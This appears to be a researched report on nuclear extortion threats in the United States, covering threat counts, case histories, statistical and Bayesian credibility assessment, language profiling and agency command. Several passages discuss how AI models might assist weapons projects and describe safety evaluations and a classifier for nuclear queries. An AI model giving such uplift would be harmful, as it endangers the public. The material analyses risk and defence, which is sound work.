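Some of this progress has stopped. Russia and the United States, which hold the world's largest stocks of bomb material, ended almost all their cooperation on nuclear security after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, so each now knows less about how well the other guards its stocks. American security rules for power reactors may also loosen. In June 2026 the NRC proposed a major revision of these rules, following an executive order from President Donald Trump. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism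 Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) argues that the plan would let plant owners drastically weaken their protection against attack. The group has long campaigned for stricter nuclear regulation. The proposal concerns attacks on reactors more than theft of bomb material.

### Where the argument stands

Experts still disagree, though mostly about emphasis. In *The Nuclear Terrorism Threat* (2016), Jenkins argued that the danger was overblown and that measures to stop more states from getting nuclear weapons would largely address the terrorist threat too. John Lauder, a former head of the CIA's Nonproliferation Center, replied that the threat was growing and that governments should prepare for it immediately.

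The technical dispute has shifted from whether terrorists could obtain secret information to whether they would have the necessary skills. Sceptics point out that building a bomb requires tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing, and that terrorists would rarely have anyone with experience. The National Academies are not convinced that this would stop a sophisticated group. States have almost always succeeded in their first nuclear test, even without experienced bomb-builders. But states had laboratories and could work without fear of a police raid. A terrorist leader who gathers specialists for months also gives the authorities more chances to discover them.

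AI systems could affect this balance. A model that explains the published literature, checks calculations and points out mistakes might replace some of the specialists a group would otherwise have to recruit, each of whom is a potential informer. It could also help a group plan a long project. But it could not provide the fissile material, and written advice only partly replaces practical skill.

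There is little public evidence on how much models help, partly because marking the answers in a realistic test requires classified knowledge. In its December 2024 safety report on the o1 model, OpenAI described tests of nuclear knowledge but said it could not assess some steps of weapons development without classified information. Anthropic asked the government for help, and specialists from the National Nuclear Security Administration began testing its models in 2024. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it and the agency had built a classifier that separated worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones with 96 per cent accuracy in early trials.

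That figure measures how well the company can spot a dangerous question, not how useful the answer would be to someone who got past the filter. Models have also become much more capable since then. Neither company's results establish how much a current model would help a small group that already had the material.

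## How many threats there have been and how many were real

As far as the public record goes, nobody who has threatened an American city with a nuclear bomb has ever had one. The number of threats is harder to establish. Published totals range from about 70 to about 350, depending on the year and the definition of a threat.

### Reconciling the counts

| Source | Period | What the number covers | Threats | Field responses |
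|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles Times | to August 1986 | nuclear threats the FBI investigated | more than 70 | 20 |
| Richelson's list, as reported by the Federation of American Scientists | 1970–1993 | nuclear extortion threat events | 103 | not given |
| Time | 1975 to January 1996 | threats NEST evaluated | 110 | about 30 |
| Richelson | 1974–1996 | threats and incidents NEST evaluated | more than 100 | a dozen |
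| Reed | 1970 to about 2012 | domestic threats involving a home-made bomb, a stolen weapon, a dirty bomb or a reactor | some 350 | not given |

The first four totals are more consistent than they seem. The newspaper's figure for 1986 and Richelson's list both work out to a little over four threats a year since 1970. Another two years at that rate would bring the total to about Time's 110.

Reed's total doesn't fit with the others. If his 350 threats include Richelson's 103, nearly 250 arrived between 1994 and 2012, or about 13 a year, three times the earlier rate. Threats may well have increased after September 11, 2001, when nuclear terrorism was constantly in the news. Reed may also have used a broader definition, since he gives the number while describing the government's assessment programme, whose staff may have logged messages too weak for other lists to include. The published figures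 don't distinguish between these explanations, and nobody seems to have published a newer total. Tilden and Boyd (2023) wrote in *Nerds, ninjas, and neutrons* that hoaxes and blackmail attempts "soon became all too common" in the 1970s, but gave no number.

The counts of field responses are less consistent. Richelson counts a dozen by 1996, fewer than the 20 the newspaper reported a decade earlier, and Gizmodo reports at least 18 major investigations between 1975 and 1989. The most likely reason is that Richelson counted only the times a team travelled, while the others included cases where NEST prepared to go or gave advice remotely. Time's figure of 30 could include drills, since Reed mentions some 30 "exercises and deployments" between 1975 and 1994.

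Deployments were usually small. By 1996, NEST could send up to 600 people and more than 150 tons of equipment, but according to Richelson it had never sent more than 45 people. He must mean in response to threats, because more than 100 team members helped look for a crashed Soviet satellite in Canada in 1978. The dozen threats that required deployments were not all real, although his summary could suggest that they were by saying that "the others were hoaxes". In the Union Oil case, which was one of the dozen, 40 people searched for three days for a bomb that did not exist.

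The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has newer international figures, but they count incidents in which radioactive material slipped out of official control through theft, smuggling or careless disposal, rather than threats. Its database holds 4,626 incidents from 1993 through 2025, of which 359 probably involved trafficking or malicious use, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026). For 2024 alone, the IAEA (2025) reported 147 incidents, three of them in that category. The database includes lost industrial gauges that nobody used in a threat and omits extortionists who had no material. The figures are more useful as a guide to what an extortionist might be able to get. Most seizures of material that could go into a weapon have involved grams, and the last one involving kilograms was in 1994.

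### Who wrote the letters and what they wanted

The people known to have made nuclear threats in the United States include the Orlando schoolboy and a worker at a nuclear fuel plant. Jenkins suspected in 1977 that mentally disturbed people were responsible for many of the hoaxes, and thought most of them wanted only to cause disruption. This was a guess, since many of those who made threats were never caught and the police had only their letters as evidence.

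Most of the well-known demands were for money, and the amounts varied widely. The Union Oil extortionist wanted $100,000 and the one in Boston wanted $200,000. In 1975 someone demanded $30 million in small unmarked bills and threatened to set off a nuclear bomb that they said was hidden in New York City if they weren't paid.

The New York letter worried officials because of the drawing that came with it. Tilden and Boyd quote a later description of its author as someone with "more than a passing acquaintance with nuclear physics". This opinion was better informed than the one the Orlando police had got five years earlier, but it too was only about the author's knowledge and didn't establish what the author possessed.

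The FBI left a dummy ransom at the drop site, as it had in Boston. Nobody collected it, and the extortionist never wrote again. Officials never learned who had made the drawing, and the case is counted as a hoax because no bomb went off in New York.

Some authors wanted political change. In March 1977 the FBI received a letter addressed to "the economic dictators of the United States", which said that a small nuclear bomb was buried in Washington. Meyer (1977), in *Threat to Detonate a Nuclear Bomb in Washington, D.C.*, sent the text to the director of the CIA. The letter made six demands:

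1. Rich families must give up their holdings.
2. Boards drawn from workers and the public must run multinational corporations.
3. Similar boards must run the national media.
4. The Trilateral Commission, a private forum of politicians and business leaders that the letter called a "secret government", must disband.
5. The government must release political prisoners and review the sentences of black and other minority prisoners.
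6. The media must print the whole letter, word for word.

The letter writers allowed a week for publicity and a month for the first concrete steps, and promised five days' warning before the explosion. They also claimed to have a second device and more plutonium. A CIA psychiatrist pointed out that the government could not meet the demands, that the deadlines were very loose, and that the writers had offered to negotiate but provided no way to do so. The FBI concluded that they wanted publicity and did nothing beyond sending the letter to its laboratory.

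In the mid-1980s, another letter threatened to put plutonium in New York City's reservoirs unless the authorities dropped charges against Bernhard Goetz, who had shot four people on the subway. Tests found minute traces of plutonium in the water, according to World's Water's *Anonomous note threatens to contaminate NYC's reservoirs*, but scientists could not tell whether the sample had been contaminated before it reached them. The letter may therefore have been a hoax.

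### Empty threats, real material and real danger

The great majority of American cases were hoaxes in which the author had nothing but a letter. The word doesn't fit a few others, in which the author had real radioactive material but no bomb. One was the fuel plant worker who had stolen low-enriched uranium in North Carolina in 1979, and the theft is why the Los Angeles Times described all but one of the cases as hoaxes.

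A very small number of extortionists had the means to do serious harm, though none had a nuclear explosive. In 1972, hijackers threatened to crash an airliner into the nuclear site at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. In 1980, an extortionist put a huge dynamite bomb in a Nevada casino, which was not a nuclear threat but showed that a private extortionist could build a bomb that experts could not disarm.

The best-documented foreign case, Shamil Basayev's package in a Moscow park, involved real radioactive material. During the summer and autumn of 1995, he repeatedly threatened Russia with new attacks if its forces continued their operations in Chechnya. Kolesnikova's *Case study* describes what followed. On 14 October he showed reporters a container that he said was radioactive, and claimed to have hidden four more like it around Russia. On 21 November he showed Elena Masyuk, a reporter for the Russian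 television channel NTV, where to find a package in Moscow's Izmailovo Park. Two days later she went there with a radiation meter and found it in a snowdrift, and the security service heard about it from the journalists.

The package was much less dangerous than it sounded. Russia's emergencies ministry measured 600 microroentgens an hour at a distance of one metre, consistent with The Independent's figure of at least 30 times the normal background. Someone who sat a metre away for a day would have received roughly three weeks' worth of natural radiation. Handling the package would have been much more dangerous, because the reading at one centimetre was over 3,000 times higher. The ministry said the package weighed about 15 kilograms. According to Frontline's *Izmailovsky Park*, the CIA put the weight at 32 kilograms but thought the package probably contained only a small quantity of caesium.

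Officials tried to calm the city while they checked for more radioactive material. They switched on a network of radiation sensors across Moscow, which found nothing else, and the interior minister said the container was "not dangerous in any way", according to *No More 'Hot Spots' Found In Moscow*, an Associated Press report in The Spokesman-Review. Basayev displayed another container in December, and the war continued.

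Basayev had proved that he could get radioactive material and leave it in the capital, which no American extortionist had done. Most Russian experts believe he took the material from inside Chechnya, where a radioactive waste site and more than 20 other facilities had been poorly guarded since 1991. Caesium was easy enough to steal elsewhere in Russia too. A chronology in the Federation of American Scientists' *1996 Congressional Hearings* (1996) mentions similar containers that were stolen from a mining plant and kept by one of the alleged thieves in his vegetable garden.

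### What 350 threats without a bomb can prove

A long run of harmless threats is evidence that the next one will be harmless too, and simple statistics can put a limit on the remaining risk. If threats are independent and each has the same probability *p* of involving a nuclear explosive, the probability that none of *n* threats involves one is (1 − *p*)^*n*.

To find a 95 per cent upper bound, set this probability at 5 per cent and solve for *p*:

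(1 − *p*)^350 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.0085.

Statisticians often use the shortcut 3/*n* to estimate the upper limit of a risk when no cases have been seen. Here it gives 3/350, or just under 0.9 per cent. If the true risk per threat were higher, there would have been less than a 5 per cent chance that none of the 350 was real.

This is a ceiling, and the real probability is almost certainly far lower, because the calculation ignores everything else officials know, above all how hard it is to get fissile material. But the ceiling rises quickly when there are fewer cases. It is 2.9 per cent for Richelson's 103 threats and 22 per cent for the dozen that looked serious enough to send a team. The record is therefore reassuring about the average crank letter but provides very little evidence about one that has already alarmed the experts.

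Even a tiny probability matters when the possible harm is this large. ArtsJournal (2004) quotes a newspaper column in which Nicholas Kristof, citing a book by the Harvard professor Graham Allison, put the toll of a 10-kiloton bomb in Times Square at about 500,000 dead. That is a high figure, for a bomb that works well in one of the most crowded places in the country. Multiplying it by the probability gives the expected number of deaths per threat:

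| Probability that the bomb is real and works | Expected deaths per threat |
|---|---|
| 0.9 per cent (roughly the upper bound) | about 4,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.5 |

Even in the last row, a few specialists should spend a day reading the letter if they have some chance of stopping a real bomb, but the risk doesn't justify emptying the city. Tilden and Boyd note that mass evacuations almost always cause deaths, through traffic accidents and moving sick and elderly people, so evacuating for every letter would kill people to avoid a danger that almost certainly doesn't exist.

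In his introduction to the papers by Jenkins and Lauder, Henry Sokolski quotes Vice President Dick Cheney's much more drastic view that a one per cent chance of terrorists developing a nuclear weapon had to be treated "as a certainty in terms of our response". If officials applied this rule to extortion letters, they would have to respond to a threat with a one per cent chance of being real as if the bomb were confirmed, even though they have many options between ignoring a message and evacuating Manhattan.

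### Why the record may mislead

The calculation depends on a record that the government has only partly published. In October 2001 the CIA told President George W. Bush that terrorists might have obtained a Soviet nuclear weapon and could be taking it to New York. Press accounts suggested that the search lasted a few weeks, but according to Tilden and Boyd it lasted almost four years and found nothing worrying. The case involved an intelligence report rather than an extortion threat, but it shows how much officials can keep secret. Although they could not hide a nuclear explosion in a city, they might be able to hide a device that they had found and disarmed, and one such case would invalidate the zero in the calculation.

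The threats are also not fully independent. One person can send several letters, and news of one threat can inspire another. The Associated Press received a letter similar to the Washington one a few days before the FBI did, and it is unclear whether to count them as one threat or two. If the 350 messages amounted to only 100 independent cases, the upper bound would be about 3 per cent.

The counts also leave out attacks that came without a message, one of which did far more harm than the package in Izmailovo Park. In 1995 someone hid a caesium source in the door pocket of a truck near Moscow, and the driver sat beside it for five months. *Zheleznodorozhny criminal radiological act, 1995* (Johnston, 2007) reports that the driver received a whole-body dose of 800 rad, which is often fatal, and developed a serious blood disorder.

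The biggest weakness is that nearly all the known American threats came from individuals or small groups who had no fissile material and hoped a letter would be enough. Another 350 such letters would lower the calculated risk further, but they would provide no evidence about a group that had actually stolen plutonium, or about an AI system, which might not demand money and would not have to collect it in person at a drop site.

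## Deciding whether a threat is credible

After a long run of hoaxes, the next nuclear threat will probably be empty too, but officials still have to judge each new letter, often within days. Reed points out that sending a search team every time would waste a great deal of money. In 1977 the Department of Energy and the NRC paid for a project to find a better way of deciding when to send one. The Livermore laboratory directed it, working with Los Alamos, RAND and the Syracuse Research Corporation.

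The project produced a working assessment service. According to the 1985 study of extortion letters, *Using Stylistic Analysis to Assess Threat Messages* (posted online by The Black Vault), officials used the assessments to decide whether to send NEST, and the team took its first guidance from them once it was on the way.

Fred Jessen, who had set up the search van project at Livermore, ran the service as the Communicated Threat Credibility Assessment programme, which later became the Nuclear Assessment Program. Reed dates the programme to 1978, while *Nuclear and Radiological Threats*, a Livermore summary by Allen and Buckley, gives 1977. The programme probably received funding in 1977 and started taking cases the following year.

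### Three questions about a letter

Assessors judge a threat on behavioural resolve, technical feasibility and operational practicality.

Behavioural resolve is whether the author intends to carry out the threat. Psychologists and language specialists assess it by looking at what the author wants, how the author proposes to get it, and whether the demands make sense. The 1977 Washington letter made impossible demands, which counted against its credibility.

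Weapons scientists assess whether a threat is technically feasible. They consider whether the device in the letter could work, or whether the radioactive material could do the harm threatened. The Air Force officer who looked at the Orlando schoolboy's drawing was assessing only technical feasibility.

Operational practicality covers the steps from a workable idea to a device in place. Someone has to obtain the material, assemble the device, move it and hide it, all without attracting police attention.

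A nuclear bomb threat has to pass on all three counts to be real, so an excellent bomb drawing can't make up for the lack of a plausible source of plutonium. The three also affect one another. For example, someone who has already stolen nuclear material has solved much of the practical problem and shown considerable resolve.

### Two teams, and where their advice goes

Two teams always work on a threat and check each other's conclusions, according to Reed. The coordinating centre at Livermore then advises decision makers on whether to deploy people and equipment. The assessors do not give the order. The Los Angeles Times reported that in the 1980s an Energy Department group called the Emergency Action and Coordination Team did so.

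The programme moved to the Department of Homeland Security in 2003 but continued to serve the Energy Department, the FBI, the State Department, the NRC and the intelligence agencies. Allen and Buckley list several other duties, including work on some chemical and biological threats and help with radiation alarms. The programme's staff also track nuclear smuggling around the world. This must help them judge a letter claiming to have plutonium, because they already know what smugglers have recently stolen or tried to sell.

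Today a local police chief can reach this system through the FBI. Hoyt's *FBI Role in a WMD Event* explains that each of the bureau's 56 field offices has at least one coordinator for weapons of mass destruction, who serves as the link to headquarters. According to a 2008 FBI page, the bureau's Weapons of Mass Destruction Directorate is in charge of the whole government's credibility assessment process. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also has an on-call team that assesses every threat against a licensed nuclear site reported to the agency, according to its *Threat Assessment* page.

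Outsiders cannot easily judge how good the assessors are because, as far as the public knows, every nuclear bomb threat in the United States since 1970 has been a hoax. Someone who labeled them all hoaxes without reading the letters would have been right every time. The assessors' skill would show in whether they recognized the rare threat from someone who had a weapon or nuclear material, and in how quickly they could clear the others.

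### Working out the author from the words

Murray Miron, a psycholinguist at Syracuse University, contributed the most unusual part of the method. He studied how people produce and understand language, and he believed that a threat message revealed far more about its author than the author intended.

Miron and an FBI agent, John Douglas, explained the technique in the FBI Law Enforcement Bulletin (1979). An operator typed the message into a computer, which looked up each word in a "threat dictionary" of more than 250,000 words in over 350 categories. Miron had built the dictionary from real messages, including suicide notes, obvious hoaxes and threats that people had carried out. The program also counted misspellings, punctuation, hesitations and types of sentence. It compared the results with statistics from 15 million words of ordinary English and flagged anything unusual. An analyst used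 this profile to infer the author's background, education, personality and likely behaviour.

The idea that a note's language can give clues about its writer is older than computers. In 1932 the kidnapper of Charles Lindbergh's baby left a ransom note with "gut" for "good" and "anyding" for "anything", and Bruno Hauptmann, the man police eventually arrested, was German. But police found him because a bank teller spotted one of the ransom bills, not because of the note's language.

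Miron and Douglas made much larger claims for the modern version. Los Angeles police were looking for a masked man who had claimed on television to be an officer with knowledge of police death squads. The department later reported that Miron's analysis of his speech had narrowed the suspects from 7,000 officers to five. During the Patricia Hearst kidnapping, Miron correctly predicted that Hearst would join her captors and take part in their crimes.

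Miron also compared texts by their word choice. Each writer uses some words more often than average, and finding the same set of these "signature" words in two messages can suggest that one person wrote both. American judges disagreed about whether to admit this evidence. In 1977 a federal judge in Colorado refused to let a jury hear Miron's evidence against a man accused of threatening more than 250 companies. The judge accepted that the method could help an investigation but was uncomfortable with convicting someone on it, and prosecutors dropped the case because they had little other evidence. Eight months later a judge in Virginia allowed Miron to testify that the author of three handwritten extortion letters had also written a typed one. Prosecutors in that case already had a fingerprint and matching handwriting.

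The Colorado judge's distinction also makes sense for nuclear threats. A profile that does better than chance can help detectives decide whom to interview first, even if it would be a poor reason to imprison anyone. But the article is weak evidence that Miron's profiles were right more often than chance. He and Douglas picked the cases, reported successes, and gave no count of profiles that turned out wrong. They admitted that the technique was still developing and had limited uses.

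### What later researchers found

Other investigators have had similar successes. The Register (2008) described an email extortion case in which the FBI could not identify the culprit and the victim hired a private firm. Using software that analysed word choice, the firm's analyst, Eric Shaw, suggested the culprit was a technically skilled man over 30 who had trouble fitting in at work. The man who pleaded guilty was 43 and the rest of the profile was close, but this case, like the others, was remembered because the profiling worked.

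Chung and Pennebaker (2011) reviewed the field for the National Research Council in *Using Computerized Text Analysis to Assess Threatening Communications and Behavior*. They had met language experts who claimed accuracy of over 90 or 95 per cent, but knew of none whose method an independent laboratory had tested. They thought it inconceivable that any method, human or computerized, could reliably detect real-world deception or other psychological qualities more than 80 per cent of the time.

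They still saw some value in the effort. Their own approach focuses on style, especially function words such as "I", "the", "with" and "because". English has fewer than 200 common function words, but they make up over half of everyday speech, and people hardly notice how they use them. A writer who carefully disguises the content of a message may therefore leave these habits unchanged. Counts of such words correlate modestly but reliably with personality and demographic traits. In *In the Wake of Hate*, a study of anonymous threats during the 2016 presidential election, Nick likewise considers this kind of analysis useful for predicting violence but far from foolproof.

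To learn which features distinguish real threats from bluffs, researchers need a large set of similar messages and a record of what happened after each one. Chung and Pennebaker note that researchers rarely have such data. They cannot have it for nuclear bomb threats, because the public record contains several hundred empty threats and no real one. Assessors therefore have to borrow their rules from kidnappings, letter bombs and ordinary extortion, and hope that nuclear extortionists write the same way.

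### Wilmington, January 1979

The best-documented test of the system began with a theft at a General Electric nuclear fuel plant in Wilmington, North Carolina. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Attempted Extortion* (1979), a circular to other licensed plants, describes the case based on preliminary information.

On the evening of Friday 26 January, a temporary contractor who had worked the day shift drove back to the plant and went in with the night shift. The guard accepted his Florida driver's licence as a staff badge. Workmen had removed a gate to install truck scales, so he could drive up to the building, and a faulty lock let him into the controlled area. He took two five-gallon cans of uranium oxide powder and left just before midnight, about an hour after he arrived.

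At about eight on Monday morning, the plant's general manager found a letter and a vial of brown powder at his office door. The writer claimed to have two cans from the plant, gave their serial numbers and weight, and demanded $100,000 in cash by Thursday. Otherwise he would send samples to newspaper editors, senators and anti-nuclear groups. If he still wasn't paid, he would scatter one can of powder through a large American city. He would then scatter the other through a second city unless he received another $100,000.

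The manager checked the numbers and found that they were genuine and the cans were missing. *Safeguards System Response in an Actual Uranium Diversion Incident* (Hendry, 1980) reports that the plant's accounting system had detected the loss before the letter arrived. Hendry worked for General Electric, but the NRC's inspectors also concluded that the accounting system had worked.

The FBI took over the case that day and sent the letter to Miron, who worked on a profile alongside the NEST scientists. On Wednesday a second vial turned up at the local newspaper, with a note suggesting that the paper ask the plant what was in it. On Thursday, the day of the deadline, FBI agents arrested a 39-year-old temporary employee. They recovered the uranium from a field about eight kilometres from the plant, according to *F.B.I. thwarts uranium plot* (1979), a Reuters report in the New Zealand newspaper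 The Press.

Judged by the three questions, the threat was credible, but it was not very dangerous. The extortionist had stolen the material, had a car to move it, and had begun sending out samples before his own deadline. A Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) document list records the stolen material as 66 kilograms of uranium enriched to 2.6 per cent, so it held at most about 1.5 kilograms of uranium-235 and was far too dilute for a bomb. An NRC spokesman told reporters that a person would have to stay in a visible cloud of the powder for about ten minutes to be injured. Scattering it in a city would have caused alarm and an expensive clean-up, but probably few injuries.

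Miron and the NEST scientists concluded that the author had no technical training and probably worked at the plant. Tilden and Boyd report in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that both inferences were correct, and they present the case as a success for this kind of analysis. The success was modest, because the letter gave the serial numbers of two cans that really had disappeared, which pointed to an insider without any help from psycholinguistics. Miron's written preliminary report, which is among the files Richelson published, also came too late to have helped much in finding the suspect. Jessen sent it on from Livermore on 1 February, the day of the arrest, though Miron may have telephoned his conclusions earlier.

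The profile still shows that treating clumsy science as proof of a hoax could lead an assessor to dismiss a real threat. Its subject had no technical training, but he had 66 kilograms of uranium, and his threat was credible because the cans were missing.

The day after the arrest, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission sent every licensed fuel plant *Information Notice No. 79-02, Attempted Extortion* (1979), which advised extra caution in case the publicity inspired imitators.

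### How far a piece of evidence should move the estimate

Assessors never start from nothing. They start from the low probability that any nuclear threat is real, and the evidence in a particular case moves it up or down. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, gives the size of the move:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more often the evidence would turn up with a real threat than with a hoax.

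Suppose that 0.3 per cent of threats are real, or about one in 350. That rate is high but consistent with the record of past threats. Suppose the assessors then find evidence that is 20 times more likely to come from a real extortionist than from a hoaxer. The odds that the threat is real rise from 0.003 to 0.06, and the probability rises from 0.3 per cent to about 6 per cent.

Suppose that out of 10,000 threats, 30 are real and 9,970 are hoaxes. If a piece of evidence appears in 80 per cent of the real threats and 4 per cent of the hoaxes, it appears in 24 real threats and about 399 hoaxes. Of the 423 threats with that evidence, 24 are real, or 5.7 per cent, which many people find surprisingly low.

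| Probability before | After evidence 4 times likelier from a real threat | After evidence 20 times likelier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 per cent | 1.2 per cent | 5.7 per cent |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.04 per cent | 0.2 per cent |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.0004 per cent | 0.002 per cent |

The middle column shows roughly the most that language analysis could add. A test that is right 80 per cent of the time for both real threats and hoaxes, the limit Chung and Pennebaker suggested, has a likelihood ratio of 80 to 20, or 4. A positive result would raise the probability that a threat is real from 0.3 per cent to just over 1 per cent. Physical checks can raise or lower the probability much more. If a count of the country's fissile material would reveal nine thefts out of ten and finds nothing missing, the 6 per cent probability falls back to about 0.6 per cent.

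If two teams each found separate evidence with a likelihood ratio of 20, the probability of a real bomb would rise from 0.3 per cent to about 55 per cent. But if both teams are impressed by the same drawing, they have found only one piece of evidence. Multiplying their ratios would count the drawing twice and make a mildly worrying letter look like a probable bomb. A second team is therefore more useful for catching the first team's mistakes than for adding to its confidence.

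### The cost of being wrong

If an assessor dismisses a real threat as a hoax, a city could be destroyed. Treating a hoax as real wastes money and time, may leave the team in the wrong city when something else happens, and can reward a hoaxer who wanted attention. The FBI says on its *Weapons of Mass Destruction* page that the number of hoaxes diverts police from real threats.

As a rule of thumb, a response is worth making if

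probability that the threat is real > cost of the response ÷ loss it would prevent if the threat is real

Suppose a search costs $2 million and has a one-in-ten chance of preventing $100 billion of damage if the bomb is real. The search would then prevent an average of $10 billion of damage for a real bomb, so it is worth making if the probability that the bomb is real is above 0.02 per cent.

If the starting probability that a threat is real were 0.3 per cent, officials would have to search after every letter, and assessing the letters would serve little purpose. At 1 in a million, they would not search even after evidence with a likelihood ratio of 20. Assessment changes the decision at some probabilities in between, such as 1 in 10,000, where a search is not worthwhile before the evidence comes in but clearly is afterwards. Assessing first, as the government does, only makes sense if officials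 believe that the typical threat is much less likely to be real than 0.3 per cent.

Responses that take less effort need less evidence to justify them. Calling the plants that hold fissile material takes very little effort, so officials should do it for almost any letter that isn't plainly absurd, and go further only if what they learn makes the threat more worrying.

### When the experts disagree

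Weapons laboratories sometimes reach different conclusions about a threat, as they did in the 1986 exercise Mighty Derringer. If one laboratory puts the chance of a real bomb at 1 per cent and another at 20 per cent, an average of about 10 per cent represents neither view and hides why they disagree.

Officials should first ask whether the disagreement affects the decision. Both figures are far above the threshold for the hypothetical search, so the team should set out while the scientists continue to argue. For a more drastic step, such as an evacuation, the gap between the figures might change the decision. Officials then need to know which of the three questions the laboratories disagree about. A dispute over whether a design would work might depend on one assumption about the material, which another message from the extortionist or a check at a storage site could settle. If nobody can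 settle it in time, the decision makers should hear both estimates and the reasons for them. A single agreed number would be easier to brief, but it would hide the risk they are taking.

### Hoaxers who use a chatbot

Miron's method assumed that the person making the threat had chosen the words. That is no longer a safe assumption, because anyone can ask a language model to draft or rewrite a letter. The spelling, grammar and function words may then come from the model, and could mislead an analyst who uses them to infer the writer's age, schooling or native language. Two strangers who use the same chatbot could also appear to be one author. The tests and court cases described above all date from before such tools were in common use, so their modest results don't apply to text that a model may have written.

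Technical fluency is also weaker evidence than it once was. A drawing like the one in the 1975 New York letter would be less impressive today, because a chatbot can supply textbook physics to someone who has never studied it. In the whole-number example, the alarming evidence appeared in 4 per cent of hoaxes. If chatbots raised that to 20 per cent and the rate among real threats stayed the same, the likelihood ratio would drop from 20 to 4, and the estimated probability that the threat was real would drop from almost 6 per cent to 1.2 per cent.

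Assessors could also make the opposite mistake of treating every sign of machine writing as evidence of a hoax. A person with stolen caesium can use a chatbot as easily as a hoaxer can. Unless real extortionists turn out to use chatbots much less than hoaxers do, polished machine-written prose is almost no evidence either way.

Some of the evidence assessors look for does not depend on whether a person or a chatbot wrote the threat. The extortionist still has to decide what to demand and how to receive it, and detectives can still investigate how the letter was delivered. If a chatbot wrote it, the company that runs the chatbot may have a record of the request. The Wilmington manager would have learned just as much from checking his shelves if a chatbot had written the letter.

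Assessors therefore now rely more on physical evidence and on how quickly the owners of nuclear material can account for it. Officials can check the records of American plants within hours, but they may have no quick way to find out whether any material in Russia is missing.

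## Who is in command

The assessors at Livermore only give advice. If they conclude that a threat may be real, the FBI, the Energy Department, the military, FEMA and the city's own officials may all have to act within hours, and they answer to different bosses. As a basic rule, the FBI leads the effort to find and disable a bomb inside the United States, the State Department leads abroad, and FEMA leads the rescue if the bomb goes off. But a lead agency commands fewer people than its title suggests, and more than one agency can lead at the same time.

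### How the FBI came to lead

Reed traces the FBI's lead role to the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which gave the bureau the job of investigating crimes under the Act. This investigative authority did not settle who should direct a team of physicists with radiation detectors. On 11 June 1976 the FBI and the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) signed a memorandum on how to divide the work. When the government acknowledged NEST the following year, ERDA's press fact sheet, *Nuclear Emergency Search Team (NEST)*, described the team as technical help for the FBI.

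The military joined the arrangement in February 1980 through a three-way agreement on improvised nuclear devices. In June 1982 the FBI and the Energy Department extended their own memorandum to cover sophisticated conventional bombs, like the one that wrecked a Nevada casino two years earlier. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Emergency Search Team* (1991), a standing order for the team, lists all these agreements.

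The police lead the response to a nuclear extortion threat because an extortion letter is a crime from the moment it arrives, whether or not there is a bomb. Unlike laboratory scientists, FBI agents can get warrants, follow suspects and make arrests, and finding whoever wrote the letter may be the quickest way to find the device. Investigators also have to preserve evidence for a trial.

The FBI is now responsible for dealing with the weapon as well as finding the culprit. According to FEMA, the attorney general, acting through the FBI director, has primary responsibility for finding a weapon of mass destruction inside the country and making it safe.

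### The State Department's lead abroad

The FBI cannot simply take charge in another country. A memorandum signed by the State, Energy and Defense departments in 1982 made State the lead agency for "malevolent nuclear incidents" outside American territory. According to Richelson, who published the memorandum, the other government must ask for American help or accept an offer of it before the United States can step in, as Canada did when a Soviet satellite crashed there in 1978. NEST would do most of the Energy Department's share of the work.

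Official papers give different dates for the memorandum. Richelson's document list and a 1987 Defense Department directive date it to 28 January 1982, while the Energy Department's 1991 order dates it to 13 May. The departments may have signed on different days.

When the US helps respond to a threat abroad, the host country keeps primary responsibility, and every American agency working there needs the US ambassador's approval. According to an archived NNSA fact sheet, NEST's advisers travel with a State Department support team, the overseas counterpart of a domestic team led by the FBI. In 1980 NEST practised an overseas response in New Mexico, which participants treated as a foreign country so that the State Department could lead.

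*Nuclear Emergency Support Team Capabilities* (2026), the Department of Energy's current order for the team, requires officials to put readiness for domestic missions ahead of foreign assistance, so domestic missions come first if there are not enough specialists for both.

### Leading without commanding

FEMA distinguishes between command, which means giving orders under explicit legal authority, and coordination, which means sharing information and analysis among the people in charge. The FBI commands its own agents but has to coordinate with nearly everyone else.

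In 1991, the FBI could ask for NEST, but only the Energy Department's deputy assistant secretary for military application could approve a full deployment. A single Energy official directed all the department's people at the scene. The FBI had more say once the team arrived. Energy officials had to coordinate their press releases with the bureau's senior agent and get the agent's agreement before sending the team home.

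The 2026 order gives the NEST director much more authority. The director now approves the team's deployment and commands it in the field. In an emergency, the director can depart from the Department of Energy's rules but must explain the decision in writing within 24 hours. If officials cannot agree on what NEST should do, the deputy secretary of energy decides. These changes should save time, although the director still has no authority over the FBI or the military.

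The armed forces keep a similar independence. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Response to Improvised Nuclear Device (IND) Incidents* (1987), the FBI's senior agent was the senior US government official at a domestic incident, but the military's representative kept operational control of military personnel. The Army covered most of the continental United States, while the Navy covered Navy and Marine Corps bases and underwater threats. Bomb disposal teams had to be ready to leave within four hours. A separate department directive required the military to support the FBI if a crime caused a radiological accident.

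FBI bomb technicians are now mainly responsible for disabling a device in the United States, with support from military specialists. Soldiers might also have to seize a bomb from armed people. Federal law generally keeps the armed forces out of police work, but section 831 of the criminal code makes an exception for nuclear material. In an emergency that civilian police cannot handle, the attorney general can ask the defense secretary for troops, who may then conduct searches and make arrests.

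NEST trains for "permissive and uncertain" surroundings, which excludes openly hostile ones, so its scientists would have to wait until any shooting was over. The team may also need other agencies to protect it.

### The presidential directives

The early agreements focused more on the threat than on what would happen if the response failed. President Bill Clinton addressed that gap in Presidential Decision Directive 39, which he signed in June 1995, after the Tokyo nerve gas attack and the Oklahoma City bombing. It put the FBI in charge of crisis management at home (stopping the attack and catching those responsible) and FEMA in charge of consequence management (looking after the victims). Under the plans that followed, the FBI kept the overall lead until the attorney general passed it to FEMA.

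Radiological emergencies came under a different plan, in which a lead agency coordinated the whole federal response and FEMA coordinated only the non-radiological support (Federal Register, 1996). A dirty bomb could have come under both plans.

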